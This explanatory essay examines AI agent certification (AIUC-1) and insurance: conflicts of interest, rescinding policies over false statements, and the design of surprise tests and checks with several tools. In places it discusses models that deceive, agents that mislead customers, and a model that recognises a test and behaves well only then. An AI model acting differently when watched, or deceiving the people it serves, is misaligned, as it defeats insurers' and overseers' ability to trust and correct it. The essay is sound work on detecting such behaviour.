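AIUC's customers pay it to certify the systems they build. In the podcast interview, Kvist broadly confirmed a price of five to six figures a year. AIUC also writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects the other evidence and writes the reports. Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the standard.

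The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating agencies. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. An issuer that disliked its rating could threaten to take its business to another agency. AIUC has no close competitor yet in certifying agents, but Labenz suggested that a competitor could create the same pressure.

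AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a financial stake in the result. Kvist argues that the rating agency Moody's had only trust at stake, so bad ratings did not directly cost it money. He prefers the comparison with the UL mark on electrical products, which began with insurers that had to pay when buildings burned down. Labenz found this persuasive, but he had invested in AIUC.

AIUC has less at stake than the insurers that pay claims on its policies. It acts as a managing general agent, a company that designs and prices policies for other insurers. Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's founders, explained that AIUC's insurance income depends on those insurers' profit, so if losses are large it gets much less or nothing. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) also distinguishes AIUC from the insurers that pay claims, and names Beazley as one of AIUC's insurance partners. Mindgard sells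 AI security tests, so it has a commercial interest in how companies prepare for certification.

To illustrate this stake with invented figures, suppose AIUC earns $100,000 a year for certifying the refund agent and a 20 per cent commission, about $26,000, on the agent's $132,000 premium. If the agent causes a $2 million loss, the partner insurer pays it. AIUC would keep the certification fee but could lose the $26,000, and perhaps commission on other customers' policies if its pay depends on their combined results. If the customer had bought only the certificate, AIUC would have no commission to lose.

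Kvist adds that if losses were large, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. This gives AIUC a strong reason to avoid frequent losses, which would show up within a year or two. It gives AIUC less reason to look hard for a rare defect, because the company might collect fees for many years before the defect caused a loss. Rating agencies faced a similar threat to their reputations, and it did not prevent the inflated ratings.

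A useful test of independence, suggested by Desai, is whether the firm assessing a set of controls also helped design them. Dattani said in the interview that AIUC had worked closely with its smallest customer to implement the required safeguards and fix problems its tests had found. That may well have made the product safer, but by Desai's test it also deserves scrutiny. Desai does not apply the test to AIUC, and Schellman earns money from AIUC-1 audits.

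In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accountants follow long-established rules on independence. But a SOC 2 report does not cover the risks particular to AI agents, so buyers would still depend on AIUC's tests for those.

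None of this shows that AIUC has issued a certificate it should have refused. An underwriter at another insurer can still use AIUC's test results, but should ask to see the failures as well as the certificate.

### Putting insurers' capital at risk

Several proposed laws would extend the arrangement in which developers pay their own assessors. Under these laws, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot that allows the state to approve up to five. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

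The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that assess them, giving those organisations a reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a serious defect would have to pay for the damage from its own capital, so it should want an accurate assessment even if the developer does not.

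Insurers risk their own capital, which is a much larger stake than a commission. But they also compete for customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this competition pushes them towards light assessments. The history of cyber insurance supports their argument. Despite that stake, cyber insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A lax insurer can take customers from stricter ones for several years before the losses arrive.

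Developers required by law to buy insurance could still look for the least demanding insurer. The largest might instead use captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company, as Trout notes companies such as Google and Microsoft already do. If the law accepted a captive, the capital at risk would belong to the developer whose model was being assessed. Trout prefers a mutual or a single joint insurer for catastrophic risks, partly because neither would depend on one developer. With only one insurer, developers also could not seek easier terms from a competitor, though members of a mutual might still agree to be lenient with one another.

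### Cancelling a policy over a false statement

An insurer can try to cancel a policy if the customer obtained it with a false statement. In a well-known example, Travelers issued a cyber policy in April 2022 to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The application asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for "administrative or privileged access". ICS answered yes.

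In May, ransomware attackers hit ICS. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had not been using multi-factor authentication to protect its servers. It refused the claim and sued to cancel the $1 million policy, according to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known about the missing authentication, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). By late August the two sides had agreed to treat the policy as "null and void, from its inception", Insurance Journal reported.

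ICS therefore lost all its cover under the policy, including for the attack. But because the parties settled, no court decided whether the answer was false. The question did not mention servers, and *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by another law firm, Taft, suggested that Travelers might have had difficulty convincing a jury. An insurer that wants to rely on a statement about interpretability needs to ask a much more precise question. It could ask the developer to list every analysis it ran on that version of the model to look for deception, with the results, rather than ask whether the model is free of deception, which invites an opinion. An investigator could later check the list against the developer's logs.

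The threat of losing the policy should work well against a developer that believes its own tests. Suppose that four of its five analyses flag the model and one does not. With the error rates in the example, the model has about a 98 per cent chance of being defective. If the developer reported only the clean result, it would get a discount on a policy that it would very probably need and might then lose. But a developer that trusted its model and dismissed the four flags as false alarms would see little risk in leaving them out.

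For most AI agents, the developer is not the policyholder. If a bank insures an agent and repeats the developer's false claim in good faith, the insurer can cancel the policy and leave the bank without cover, while the developer loses nothing unless its contract with the bank makes it responsible. If a thousand policyholders relied on the same claim, the insurer could try to cancel all their policies just after a shared defect had caused them losses. It would be better for the developer to make the claim directly to the insurer and agree to pay if it was false.

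Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to check statements on an application is costly for both the insurer and the policyholder. In the ICS case, a simple check in April might have led the company to fix the problem before the attack.

### Surprise tests, second tools and undisclosed findings

Mindgard advises companies to test themselves between AIUC-1's quarterly tests, so that they "fail privately" and have time to fix what they find. This is good advice for a company that wants a safer agent, but a company that knows when the test will happen can also prepare a special version of its agent for the test.

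Suppose that a supplier uses an unapproved version on one day in five, but never on the day of a scheduled test. Four scheduled tests a year would never catch it. Four checks on random days would catch it with probability

$$
1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59
$$

and twelve would catch it 93 per cent of the time. These checks need not be full audits, since comparing a checksum takes very little work. The penalty also has to be clear. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001, which include special audits and procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published an equivalent procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

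Even if the developer has no warning of a test, the model could recognise it as a test and behave well. Sampling real conversations without notice would make it harder for the developer to prepare and for the model to detect that it is being tested.

Using several independent tools makes it harder for a developer to choose one it knows its model will pass. Huang and Hooker recommend combining methods, treating their results as signals instead of proof, and checking the model's decisions for real groups of customers. An insurer could compare a probe's result with a sample of the refund agent's decisions.

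But a second tool adds little if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose two tools each catch 80 per cent of defects. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 96 per cent. If 15 per cent of defects were invisible to both, and their other errors were independent, they would catch only 85 per cent, and adding similar tools would not raise that figure. This is a concern for interpretability because researchers have tested most tools on the same few kinds of planted defect. The insurer should therefore choose a second tool that works differently, and choose it after the developer has submitted its first result.

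An insurer could also refuse to pay for losses from a defect that the policyholder had found but not disclosed. This would be less drastic than cancelling the policy. If the bank had hidden a report that its agent sometimes revealed account numbers, it would lose cover for those leaks but keep it for wrong refunds. No insurer appears to have published such a term for interpretability findings.

The main difficulty would be linking the finding to the loss. If a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception" had been unusually active in March, and the agent misled a customer in June, the insurer and the policyholder could argue at length about whether the two were related. The exclusion would work better for findings with a fixed meaning, such as a registered probe failing to reach its pass mark.

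It would also give companies a reason not to test, since a company that has run no tests has no findings to disclose. An insurer would therefore have to require certain tests as a condition of cover, and promise not to raise the premium if the company reports a problem and fixes it promptly. Even then, the insurer might learn of a hidden result only from someone who had seen it, such as a researcher who ran the four analyses that the developer left out. Trout notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects whistleblowers.
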